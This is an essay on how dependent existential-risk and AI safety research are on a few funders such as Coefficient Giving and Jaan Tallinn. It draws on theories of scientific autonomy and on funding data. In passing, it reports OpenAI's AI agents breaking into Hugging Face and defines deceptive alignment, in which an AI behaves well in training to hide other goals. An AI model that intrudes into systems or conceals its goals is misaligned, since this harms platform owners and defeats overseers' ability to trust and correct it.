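# Measuring the intellectual and financial independence of existential-risk and AI safety research

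## The two research fields, their institutions and their funders

Existential-risk studies is research on events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. It includes technical work on the systems and governance work on the laws, standards and company rules that constrain them. The fields overlap because many researchers count AI among the gravest existential risks. But existential-risk studies also covers threats unrelated to AI, such as supervolcanic eruptions, and some AI safety work adds little to the study of existential risk, such as stopping a medical chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

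Both fields are young and grew largely on money from a few wealthy donors. The question of their independence is therefore whether researchers can choose what to study, judge one another's work and keep their jobs without those donors' consent.

### How existential-risk studies took shape

Scientists were warning of man-made catastrophe long before the field had a name. Veterans of the Manhattan Project set up the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in the early 1980s Carl Sagan and his colleagues modelled "nuclear winter", in which soot from firestorms blocks sunlight and harvests fail. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history that runs to 2020, dates the start of a unified field to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Earlier authors had mostly studied one threat at a time. Bostrom grouped the threats together and defined an existential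 risk broadly, as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His definition therefore includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, even if millions of people survive it.

Beard and Torres sort what followed into three waves. Most writers in the first were transhumanists, who want people to use technology to outgrow their biological limits. They worried about anything that might stop humanity from doing so. The second wave came with the effective altruism movement after 2009 and brought in a lot of money and people. The third draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and its researchers care less about the far future than about how present-day systems fail. For example, in a 2018 paper from Cambridge, six researchers, among them a philosopher, an ecologist and a cosmologist,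 analyse a catastrophe by which critical system breaks (the food supply, say), how the damage spreads around the world, and why nobody prevented it.

The waves overlap, and many scholars have moved between them. Beard and Bronson (2023) could still call the whole thing a "nascent academic field".

### How AI safety grew up beside it

AI safety has no founding paper of that kind. One of its origins is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in the 2000s as the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky was at first optimistic about machines more intelligent than people, but he became one of the first to worry about how to build such a machine so that its values match ours, which later writers called the control problem.

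AI safety also grew out of existential-risk research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) recalls that Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). While Bostrom was writing it, the institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, as technical AI safety researchers.

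The daily work of the two fields has since diverged. Much technical AI safety research now deals with existing models. Researchers test them for dangerous abilities, try to understand how they work internally, and look for training methods that give them the goals their developers intended. Little of this work requires a view on other existential-risk topics, such as asteroids or how many people might live in the distant future.

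### Where the researchers work

Existential-risk studies became established in academia through university centres. The Future of Humanity Institute started with three years of funding and stayed open for nineteen years, closing in April 2024, as Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which produced the 2018 paper, was founded in 2012. AI safety also has university centres, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, founded in 2016.

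Nonprofits outside universities do a good deal of AI safety research. They include MIRI, Redwood Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what AI models can do. In 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Redwood's role in the investigation therefore depended heavily on one funder's decision.

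The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also employ safety researchers. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as the stated priority, but it is now one of the companies whose models outsiders most want to examine. Governments also study these models. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models and publishes research on them. Existential-risk studies has no industrial employer on a comparable scale, which is one reason to assess the two fields separately.

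### Who pays

James Martin, a wealthy technology author, funded the launch and first years of the Future of Humanity Institute through the Oxford school that bears his name, and richer donors followed.

The best-known funder in both fields is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. GiveWell (2017) says it began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz. It became a separate organisation in June 2017. Most of its money comes from the couple. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Coefficient Giving's staff look for grants and advise on them. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its work on AI safety to 2015. The organisation has recently put more effort into advising other donors and pooling their money in shared funds.

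Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A year earlier, Coefficient Giving counted just over $4 billion in giving by Tuna and Moskovitz alone, so the totals are best treated as rough. Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to the New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

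Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his first fortune as a co-founder of Skype, gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund chooses grants through an odd and rather elaborate procedure called the S-Process. Outside evaluators, called Recommenders, each estimate how much good a further dollar would do at every applicant organisation as its grant grows. Tallinn states in the same form how far he wants to defer to each Recommender. Software then simulates different ways of dividing the money, the Recommenders debate and revise their estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the final result.

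The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a funding round in which twelve Recommenders were divided into three groups. One group recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, a research organisation that studies intelligence in living and social systems, while another recommended $12,000. A field can therefore have one donor but several judges who disagree, which a count of donors would miss. Recommenders can also have ties to applicants. Nate Soares of MIRI was a Recommender in the round, which set aside $1,607,000 for MIRI, although nearly all of that sum came from a group he did not belong to.

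The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has played a smaller role but was involved early. It gives grants and campaigns on AI policy. It also held two conferences that Sandberg considers influential, in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017.

AI companies also fund outside researchers, and some of this funding can be spent only on their own services. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 per grant in credits for its Tinker service and listed research directions it found promising (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Governments fund their own institutes and occasionally academic projects. The European Union funded the Future of Humanity Institute's first major project.

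Anthropic's shares may become a much larger source of funding than all of these. The company listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Nobody knows yet how much of this will go to AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

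More donors would make both fields less dependent on any single donor. But the new donors' wealth would rise and fall together, along with the value of the companies that AI safety researchers study. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of two existing donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, is also heavily exposed to AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In early 2025, he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

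### The link with effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out where their money or working hours will do the most good, and direct them there. It took shape when the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Effective altruists focused first on global poverty. Some then reasoned that most of the people who will ever live have not been born yet, so protecting the long-term future might matter more than anything else. This view, called longtermism, quickly leads to a concern with existential risk.

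The movement also has a method for ranking causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. AI safety scored well because few people worked on it and more money looked likely to help. Beard and Torres credit the method to Open Philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving still uses it. If they are right about its origin, many researchers came to choose their questions with a method that a funder developed for choosing grants.

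They also write that effective altruists made up a large portion of existential-risk scholars, "maybe a significant majority". This seems to be the impression of two well-placed observers rather than a count. The movement's standing suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its chief backers, went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, but its donors and alumni remain important in both fields.

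### Why independence became a question

In the early years, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute thought rich private donors who set few conditions would give them more freedom. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and it took on projects that suited academic funders because it needed the money. One was a European project on the ethics of human enhancement, which ran from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg describes the staff producing the required reports while trying to protect time for the questions they cared about. He also reprints a comment from those days that blames a shortage of private philanthropy for making the institute chase academic grants and do less relevant work.

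The worry shifted as the patrons' reach grew. Tallinn's 2025 funding round shows how wide that reach became. The sums below are recommendations, and parts of some depended on the recipient finding other donors.

| Kind of work | Recipient | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models | METR | $548,000 |
| Research on AI governance | Centre for the Governance of AI | $756,000 |
| Training new researchers | MATS | $289,000 |
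| Training new researchers | AI Safety Camp | $200,000 |
| Online forum and infrastructure | Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong | $1,311,000 |
| Political advocacy | AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 |
| Political advocacy | Encode | $516,000 |
| Journalism about AI | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | SecureDNA | $1,500,000 |

Tallinn has helped fund MATS, METR, LessWrong and Tarbell, so his money could support a researcher's training, their job, the forum where they discuss their results and the journalist who reports on them. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* uses four fellowships, including MATS and AI Safety Camp, to infer which research topics the field considers promising, so whoever funds the training has some influence over which skills new researchers learn.

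Coefficient Giving is similarly broad. It supports technical and governance research, has a fund for groups that promote effective giving and high-impact careers, and in September 2026 was looking, through its *Project Tailwind*, for people to start new organisations.

All this has an innocent explanation, since someone who believes that a problem is urgent and neglected will naturally pay for researchers, their training and people to tell politicians about the results. But the same funder may then also support the rival employers, sceptical journalists and independent advocates who usually act as outside checks on a research field. Beard and Torres raise the possibility that scholars have withheld criticism of effective altruism and of their own field for fear of losing funding. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, go further and argue that the dominant approach in existential-risk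 studies suits the interests of elites who themselves contribute to the risk.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began to offer part of its money as matching pledges. One stated purpose is to make recipients more independent. For each dollar a recipient raises from other donors, Tallinn adds a set amount, such as 50 cents, one dollar or three dollars, up to a limit. Organisations that accepted this condition got a better score in the S-Process.

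## What it means for a research field to be independent

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges are based on the idea that independence depends on where the money comes from. The early staff of the Future of Humanity Institute cared more about having time to work on their own questions. An organisation can easily have one kind of independence without the other, so it helps to define them separately.

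### Money, institutions and ideas

A field is financially independent if it could lose any one funder and still keep its main lines of research and the people who know how to pursue them. It might still lose some projects, as almost any field would if its largest funder left.

A field is institutionally independent if the organisations where its members work, publish and train can hire, promote, accept papers and award degrees under their own rules, without outside approval.

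Intellectual independence is a field's ability to choose questions, reach conclusions and judge work by its own standards. People who worry about donors mostly worry that they will weaken this independence. Secure funding and self-governing institutions help protect it but don't guarantee it. A consultancy with forty clients could lose any one of them and stay open, but its clients choose every question it studies. A small group funded by one donor's unconditional gift can study whatever it likes until the money runs out.

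Making an institution more independent can also leave its researchers with less freedom. *Autonomy and Authority in Public Research Organisations* (Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez, 2018) describes reforms in some countries that made universities and public research institutes more independent of the state. The same reforms gave managers more power over budgets and staff so that they could meet research targets set by government agencies.

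Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez also distinguish strategic autonomy, the freedom to set one's own research agenda, from operational autonomy, the freedom to decide how to tackle a problem that someone else has set. Suppose a funder invites proposals on detecting deception by AI models. Applicants keep their operational autonomy, since the funder doesn't interfere with their methods or results. But the funder has made the strategic choice of topic, so a researcher who would rather study something else has to find other funding or work on deception anyway.

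The person who provides the money doesn't always decide how it is spent. Formal authority is the right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over it. People with expertise often hold the real authority. At Coefficient Giving, much of it probably lies with the staff, who know the applicants, rather than with the funders, Tuna and Moskovitz.

### How an autonomous field handles outside pressure

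Every research field is influenced from outside, so a realistic standard of intellectual independence has to allow for some influence. *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (1991), by the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, offers such a standard. Bourdieu used "field" for a social world with its own rules and rewards, whose members compete for one another's recognition. An autonomous scientific field still receives demands from outside, but its members methodically reinterpret them. In probability theory, one of his examples, mathematicians took some problems from the law and economic life and restated them in their own terms, which led to new problems.

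*Field*, Politika's encyclopedia entry on Bourdieu's theory, explains a field's independence using refraction, a term Bourdieu borrowed from physics. Outside pressure changes direction when it enters a field, as light does when it enters glass.

A donor who fears engineered pandemics might pay for research on stopping them. In an autonomous field, researchers would turn that fear into questions they know how to answer, such as how reliably a DNA supplier can spot a dangerous order. They could also conclude that the donor's fear was exaggerated, and their colleagues would judge that conclusion by its evidence. In a field with little autonomy, the donor's own phrasing would appear in paper titles.

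For Bourdieu, autonomy comes in degrees. It grows as a field accumulates knowledge and tools that newcomers have to master, and it shrinks as outside powers tighten their control. They seem to do this most where findings could upset accepted views of society. In the most autonomous fields, the entry requirements are so high that researchers' only readers are their rivals, and only their rivals' recognition counts. Pure mathematics comes close to this. Existential-risk studies and AI safety can hardly aim for that degree of autonomy, since many of their members want governments or companies to act on the results. Climate science and public health have the same difficulty.

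Bourdieu also distinguishes between the authority scientists earn from their peers by solving problems and the authority that comes with an institutional position. The less autonomous the field, the more easily people mistake institutional authority for scientific authority. Similarly, if researchers treat a large grant as proof that the recipient's work is good, the funder becomes a judge of quality as well as a source of money.

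An autonomous field is not necessarily fair or open-minded. Its leading members can impose their own methods on everyone else. Bourdieu observes that the heads of large scientific organisations tend to define good research as research that needs expensive equipment and a large staff. Members may also share assumptions so basic that nobody thinks to debate them. A field could be narrow even if it were independent of every donor, so a dissenter's trouble getting published is not, on its own, evidence of a donor's influence.

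A field can lose its patrons without becoming autonomous. According to Politika, the growth of publishing in the early nineteenth century exposed French writers to the book market. Flaubert, Baudelaire and others then had to defend the judgement of fellow writers against the demands of buyers. In painting, a single academy controlled entry to the main exhibition, the Salon, until the middle of the century. Manet, who broke with the academy's style, had a private income.

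### Who controls reputations

The sociologist Richard Whitley treated sciences as organisations based on reputation, in which scientists do their work for colleagues who decide how much credit it deserves. Jappe, Pithan and Heinze (2018), in *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*, summarise his theory and try to measure what he called reputational control.

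Control is strong when a field's members decide which skills a researcher needs and share a technical language in which everyone has to report results. It is limited when they must "share the evaluation of task outcomes with other scientific or non-scientific groups", when their techniques are not standardised, or when few people value the reputations they confer. Strong control keeps out outsiders, who sometimes invade fields where control is weak. These outsiders are often physicists or economists.

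Jappe and colleagues tested this on the field in which researchers design citation measures for assessing research. They collected 169 measures introduced since 1972, found the papers that cited them, and mapped which organisations cited which up to 2016. Under strong control, the influential measures should come from organisations at the core of the network, and newcomers should be scarce. Instead, organisations at the periphery produced as many influential measures as those at the core, and the share of newcomers fell but stayed high. An outsider proposed the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. It soon had more citations than any earlier measure.

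The specialists had many ideas about good measurement but no accepted way to settle which measures were sound. As a result, commercial database companies set the standards in practice by choosing which measures to distribute.

A field can therefore lose control of its standards even if no funder tries to take it. If researchers can't agree on what counts as good work, someone with a database or a grant budget may decide for them. But weak control also lets in outsiders with good ideas, and Jappe and colleagues accept that closing a field can slow the growth of knowledge. Their measure can't distinguish healthy openness from weak control, because both produce many newcomers and many contributions from the periphery. In a young field such as AI safety, a high share of newcomers may just mean that the field is growing.

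### The donor who could interfere

Neither theory deals directly with a donor who has power over a field and never uses it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit worked on a general version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* introduces his view with a slave whose master is kind and mostly leaves him alone. If freedom means only that nobody interferes with you, this slave is largely free. He even becomes freer as he learns to read his master's moods and please him, which many people find absurd.

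Pettit argues instead that people are free to the extent that nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". On this view, someone who could interfere with others at will dominates them, even if they never interfere. In 1769, Joseph Priestley made the same point about the lightly taxed American colonists, arguing that the power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

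Like a slave who reads his master's moods, an applicant who has learned what a donor likes will propose only that, so the donor never has to reject a proposal or object to a report. The donor appears never to have interfered, partly because the applicant self-censored in advance. So even if a donor truthfully says they have never told anyone what to write, that is weak evidence that the researchers feel free to write what they think.

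The analogy is imperfect because nobody owns a researcher, and a donor who stops giving withholds a benefit that the researcher had no right to, which arguably isn't interference at all. Defenders of the republican view of freedom reply that need can create domination too, as when poor people depend on the whims of charity. A grant is less essential than food or shelter, and many AI safety researchers could find other well-paid work, but they might have to give up the research to take it. A donor with only modest power over each researcher can therefore have a great deal of power over whether the field exists.

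Critics also say that non-domination is only an obscure name for being secure against interference. On their view, there is nothing to worry about if a donor is so principled that she will certainly never interfere. Pettit replies that people with a reliably kind master still have a master, and he would rather reduce the master's power than improve the master's character. A more practical version of this argument is that even a principled donor can die, lose her fortune or change her mind.

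There are two ways to reduce such power. One is to make people less dependent on it, as matching pledges attempt to do. The other is to bring it under control, for example through an endowment that the donor can't take back. Republican theorists disagree about what counts as control. Some think reliable rules that everyone knows are enough, while others think the people affected must have control themselves. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. Bob has power over her, but on terms she set. A donor who let researchers choose the panel that awards the grants would be in roughly Bob's position. Tallinn's S-Process doesn't go that far, because he still makes the final decision.

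### Four test cases

A field with one donor who never intervenes has no financial independence. Its members may still have a lot of day-to-day intellectual independence, and if they judge one another's work strictly, Bourdieu and Whitley would both have reason to call the field autonomous. On Pettit's account it remains dominated. These judgments are compatible because Bourdieu and Whitley are describing how the field works now, while Pettit is describing how much of that depends on the donor's goodwill. The field would become more secure if the donor replaced annual gifts with an irrevocable endowment, even though it would still have only one donor.

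A field with twenty equal donors who share one view would survive the loss of any one of them, so it meets the definition of financial independence. But a researcher who rejects that view will probably be turned down by all twenty. Even if the donors never coordinate, her choice of questions is about as narrow as it would be under one donor. The field's funding is also less secure than it looks, since whatever changes one donor's mind may change the others' too.

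A more favourable explanation for the twenty donors' agreement is that the researchers persuaded them, in which case the field's standards would be shaping the donors' choices. One could test this by watching what the donors do when leading researchers change their minds. The field would look much more independent if the donors followed those researchers, or at least kept funding them, than if the money went to whoever still held the old view.

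A discipline that gets almost all its money from one state agency is financially dependent, and one bad budget could ruin it. Yet it could have more intellectual independence than a field with twenty donors, depending on how the agency makes decisions. Wide discretion need not amount to domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, to which Congress has delegated a great deal of discretion. This doesn't reduce citizens' freedom as long as the bank is held to a shared understanding of its goals and the means it may use. A research agency could meet a similar standard if it published its reasons, used independent reviewers and heard appeals, though few private donors do all three.

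Impartial rules do not guarantee that researchers can choose their own questions. An agency could publish a regulation listing every permitted topic and apply it impartially, which would protect researchers from anyone's whims but leave them little to decide. Whitley (2011), in *Changing Governance and Authority Relations in the Public Sciences*, finds that some forty years of reforms in many rich countries shifted authority over research priorities and the evaluation of results, to different degrees in different systems. State funding is therefore a poor guide to who chooses the questions.

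A tenured researcher who agrees with her donor may have reached her view before the donor had heard of the subject, so agreement alone isn't evidence of dependence. A better test is what would happen if she changed her mind. She would keep her salary and could publish her new view, but she might lose the grant that pays for her assistants and equipment, so she is freer to hold an opinion than to run a large project testing it.

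A research field may not be independent even if every researcher in it is. For example, a donor could pay for permanent posts and fill them with people who already agree with the donor (a selection effect). These researchers could all safely dissent, but none would want to, so the balance of opinion in the field would reflect the donor's choice.

### Quality, neutrality, popularity and size

An independent field can still be wrong. Astrologers have many paying clients and could run their own schools and journals without any large donor. Dependent researchers can also do excellent work. Bourdieu did connect autonomy with good science, however. In an autonomous field, scientists have to use scientific arguments and evidence to beat their rivals, because those rivals judge their work and look for mistakes. That is a reason to expect the field to correct errors better over time, but it doesn't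 guarantee that any particular result is right.

A research field can be independent without being neutral. Cancer researchers want to defeat cancer, and that doesn't make their trials less credible. Existential-risk researchers can likewise want humanity to survive and still disagree about which dangers are serious. Their independence is in doubt when they would lose too much by concluding that a danger is smaller than they thought.

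Popularity may even reduce a field's autonomy in Bourdieu's sense, if researchers start writing for an admiring public instead of expert critics. A field's size is weak evidence of its independence, since a few dozen scholars of a dead language, in permanent posts at different universities, may be more independent than thousands of researchers employed by one company.

Full independence may not be desirable either. *Novel Reflections on the Autonomy and Responsibility of Science* presents the argument for free inquiry alongside two others: scientists have interests besides the search for truth, so outsiders should hold them to account, and society has urgent problems that curiosity alone won't solve. Both arguments are strong for research on catastrophes, where a wrong answer could harm people who had no say in the work. They support giving outsiders some influence, but they don't show that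 a few rich donors should have it.

### What the usual indicators could show

The most direct evidence of intellectual independence would be a record of researchers who reached conclusions their funders disliked, and of what happened to their grants. Such a record is hard to compile because it would miss researchers who kept those conclusions to themselves. Assessments therefore tend to measure conditions that should make independence easier.

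Counting a field's funders and measuring each one's share of the money could show how badly the field would suffer if one of them left. It wouldn't show whether the funders think alike, whether they would lose money at the same time, or how they use their power. It can also overstate dependence, because an endowment from a single donor would look like extreme dependence even if the donor could never take it back.

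The number of permanent posts in a field could indicate how many researchers can disagree with a funder without losing their income. But job security does not guarantee a free choice of topic. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez distinguish "autonomous" research organisations, where researchers largely set the goals and standards, from "heteronomous" ones, where managers define and supervise the tasks. A permanent post in a heteronomous organisation protects a researcher's income more than her agenda. A count of posts also doesn't show who selected the people who hold them.

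Journals and learned societies come closest to what Whitley had in mind, since they could show that researchers have somewhere to judge one another's work. But a field can have both even if the judging is lax or the field's main donor pays the editors' salaries. The lack of a specialist journal is also ambiguous, because researchers may be publishing in the journals and conferences of an older discipline, where reviewers have less reason to care what the donor thinks, or they may be relying on informal discussion among people who share a funder.

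Doctoral training could show that a field can replace its members and set its own entry requirements, which matters in both Bourdieu's and Whitley's accounts. It would not show whether students learn to question the field's basic assumptions or only to work within them, and a count of doctorates would not show where graduates go next. If only one donor pays for the jobs they trained for, a larger doctoral programme gives that donor more applicants to choose from.

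## Whether dependence on a funder changes what researchers find

Spreading a field's funding and giving its researchers permanent posts would matter less if donors had no effect on findings anyway. People who worry about donors usually assume that they do have an effect. Spelled out, their argument runs like this:

1. A few donors supply most of the money.
2. Researchers can't easily replace it.
3. Those donors hold views on the questions that the researchers study.
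4. The donors' views affect who gets grants or what people are willing to say.
5. So the field's findings lean towards the donors' views.

The conclusion is about the balance of findings across a whole field. It could be true even if every researcher were honest, and a single case of a donor bullying an author wouldn't establish it.

### Where the money comes from and what could replace it

Coefficient Giving still directs most of the philanthropic money in AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that it gave $409 million in 2025, about 72 per cent of the total for the eight funders with figures for that year. Many of the estimates are guesses from public information, some grants appear under two funders, and the list leaves out governments' and companies' own research budgets.

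The concentration of funding may be falling, but Manifund estimates that Coefficient will still give $1 billion of roughly $1.85 billion in 2026, or 54 per cent. That total includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November. Without that money, Coefficient's share is 62 per cent. Some of the other funders on Manifund's list also share a donor with Coefficient. Dustin Moskovitz, who provides most of Coefficient's money, joined Jaan Tallinn in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. He is also backing Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a similar process.

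These estimates don't cover existential-risk studies as a whole, since research on nuclear war or pandemics falls outside Manifund's list.

Some researchers can find money elsewhere. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, raised more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two others as the nonprofit's principal supporters. FAR.AI might well survive the loss of one of them, depending on how much each committed.

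Replacing a donor is probably harder for researchers whose work the biggest donor doesn't want to fund. Coefficient Giving tells prospective donors that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is poorly placed to support some areas and organisations. It also says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Coefficient is recruiting donors, so it has a reason to make the opportunities sound good. But if the estimate is roughly right, some strong projects are short of money because one donor won't pay for them.

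New wealth may fill some of these gaps. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, provided that both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Only Anthropic has done so, and the money may not last. In October 2026 Chen asked people who knew the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years, and one replied that the chance was "not that low". After such a crash, a researcher who had lost one donor whose wealth came from AI would have trouble finding another.

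### What the donors believe, and whether it matters

Coefficient Giving states its opinion openly in its call for founders of new AI safety organisations, which begins, "The world is not ready for transformative AI." Someone who thought that the world was ready, or that transformative AI was a fantasy, would presumably be at a disadvantage when applying.

However, Coefficient has also paid people to argue with it. In 2023, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it ran a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The contest received 135 entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One winning essay argued that financial markets weren't expecting such AI within thirty years. Another put the default chance at below 1 per cent for "deceptive alignment",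 in which an AI behaves well in training to conceal other goals.

The six prizes came to $225,000, which wouldn't support a research group for long. A better example is the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022. Open Philanthropy considered the results the best recent challenge to its view of AI and gave the institute a separate prize of $75,000. Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for the tournament, but soon after it ended, the funder recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. So it has given at least one group whose results challenged its view enough money to continue its research. But Open Philanthropy also decided which challenges were good, and Schukraft acknowledges that other judges could reasonably have picked different winners.

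A donor with strong opinions who tries to choose grants purely on quality could still favor work they agree with, because people tend to see more quality in such work. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes an experiment in which psychologists each reviewed one of two manuscripts about student activists. The manuscripts were identical except for the conclusion, and left-leaning reviewers gave a higher rating to the one in which the activists had better wellbeing. In a similar experiment, Norwegian researchers rated a study's design more highly when its invented conclusion suited the liberal left.

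Donors sometimes state their preferences explicitly. When Good Ventures withdrew from several smaller causes, it said that it wanted to concentrate on strategies "on which our leaders feel more bought in". It added that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's, and didn't reflect the value of the affected grantees' work. The causes accounted for less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, but the withdrawal shows that a donor can end grants for reasons other than the quality of the work.

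Even if all four premises hold, findings that lean towards the donors' views may be correct. Donors and researchers may agree because both have read the same good evidence. The argument therefore gives a reason to suspect a field's consensus, but its strength depends on how the donors' views get into the research, which can happen in four main ways.

### Selection

A donor can change a field's conclusions by choosing which honest researchers to fund. Suppose 100 researchers disagree about how to estimate the chance of some catastrophe. Fifty use a method that puts it at 10 per cent, and the other fifty use one that puts it at 2 per cent. A donor finds the higher estimates slightly more convincing, and gives grants to 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. Only researchers with grants train students, and each trains two, who learn their teacher's method and join the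 field.

After one round, 110 people use the first method and 90 use the second, so the first method's share has risen from 50 to 55 per cent. If the donor keeps funding the two groups at the same rates, that share reaches 73 per cent after five rounds and 88 per cent after ten. By then the field's average estimate has risen from 6 per cent to about 9. Nobody has changed their mind or fudged a result, and none of the researchers would report any pressure if surveyed.

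This could be progress if the first method is better. Evidence would normally settle that, because students would abandon a method whose forecasts kept failing. Researchers who study catastrophes that have never happened get little such feedback. Technical AI safety researchers get more, since they can often repeat an experiment on another model. A second donor with as much money would also stop the drift if it had the opposite preference, but not if it had the same one.

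The example assumes that the method determines the answer. Selecting people for their opinions has a similar effect only if those opinions influence their results, and the evidence for that is disputed. Borjas and Breznau reanalysed an experiment in which 71 teams (158 researchers) used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The organisers had asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates.

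Most estimates were close to zero, but the rest tended to match the teams' politics. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9 per cent were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8 per cent of the pro-immigration teams' estimates. Borjas and Breznau traced about two-thirds of the gap between the two kinds of team to five choices about how to set up the analysis. Other participants, who reviewed the analyses without knowing whose they were, scored teams at both extremes lower than moderate ones.

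Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced these numbers but attributed them partly to a coding error. They said the error had in effect dropped 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect was no longer significant once those points were restored. Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that there was no coding error and that their conclusions needed no correction. If the treatment of four teams can determine whether the effect is significant, the experiment is weak evidence that researchers' opinions shape their results. It also had no funder choosing the teams, so it tests only part of how a funder could influence findings.

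### Choice of topic

Data, software and skilled people accumulate around the problems a donor chooses to fund, so the next project on those problems is cheaper and more likely to succeed. Hardly anyone gathers evidence on the neglected questions, and readers may assume from the lack of evidence that there is nothing to worry about.

For example, a donor might fund twenty studies of whether AI models deceive users and none of whether the companies selling those models do. Even if all twenty were accurate, together they would give a lopsided picture of where deception comes from.

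AI safety donors now initiate much of the work they fund. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient staff explain that they hadn't received good applications to fill some important gaps, so they closed a call for proposals to free up time for working out what the field needed and finding people to do it. On Manifund's list, the five funders that expect to give the most in 2026 account for about 89 per cent of the total. None of them has a general application open to any AI safety researcher, though Coefficient takes proposals for training, events and similar work.

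The defence is that a grant-maker who reads hundreds of proposals may well notice important gaps that individual researchers can't see. Donors also don't always get the spread of topics they planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the Freedom Track, one of three tracks in its main 2026 round, to distribute between $2 million and $4 million. The recommendations for it came to $31 million, more than for either of the other tracks. Tallinn and Moskovitz still chose to pay, but judges and applicants evidently had some influence over where the money went.

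### Self-censorship

A researcher who leaves out a conclusion because a donor might dislike it also misleads her colleagues. They see only what she published and assume that few people share their doubts, so they keep quiet too.

In September 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its grant recommendations, and three days later it publicly withdrew one. Manifund reports that the fund had learned of public statements by the recipient that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. By that account, the fund objected to the statements and not to any research finding, and most donors have some grounds on which they would refuse to support someone. Still, other applicants now know that they can lose a grant over what they say in public.

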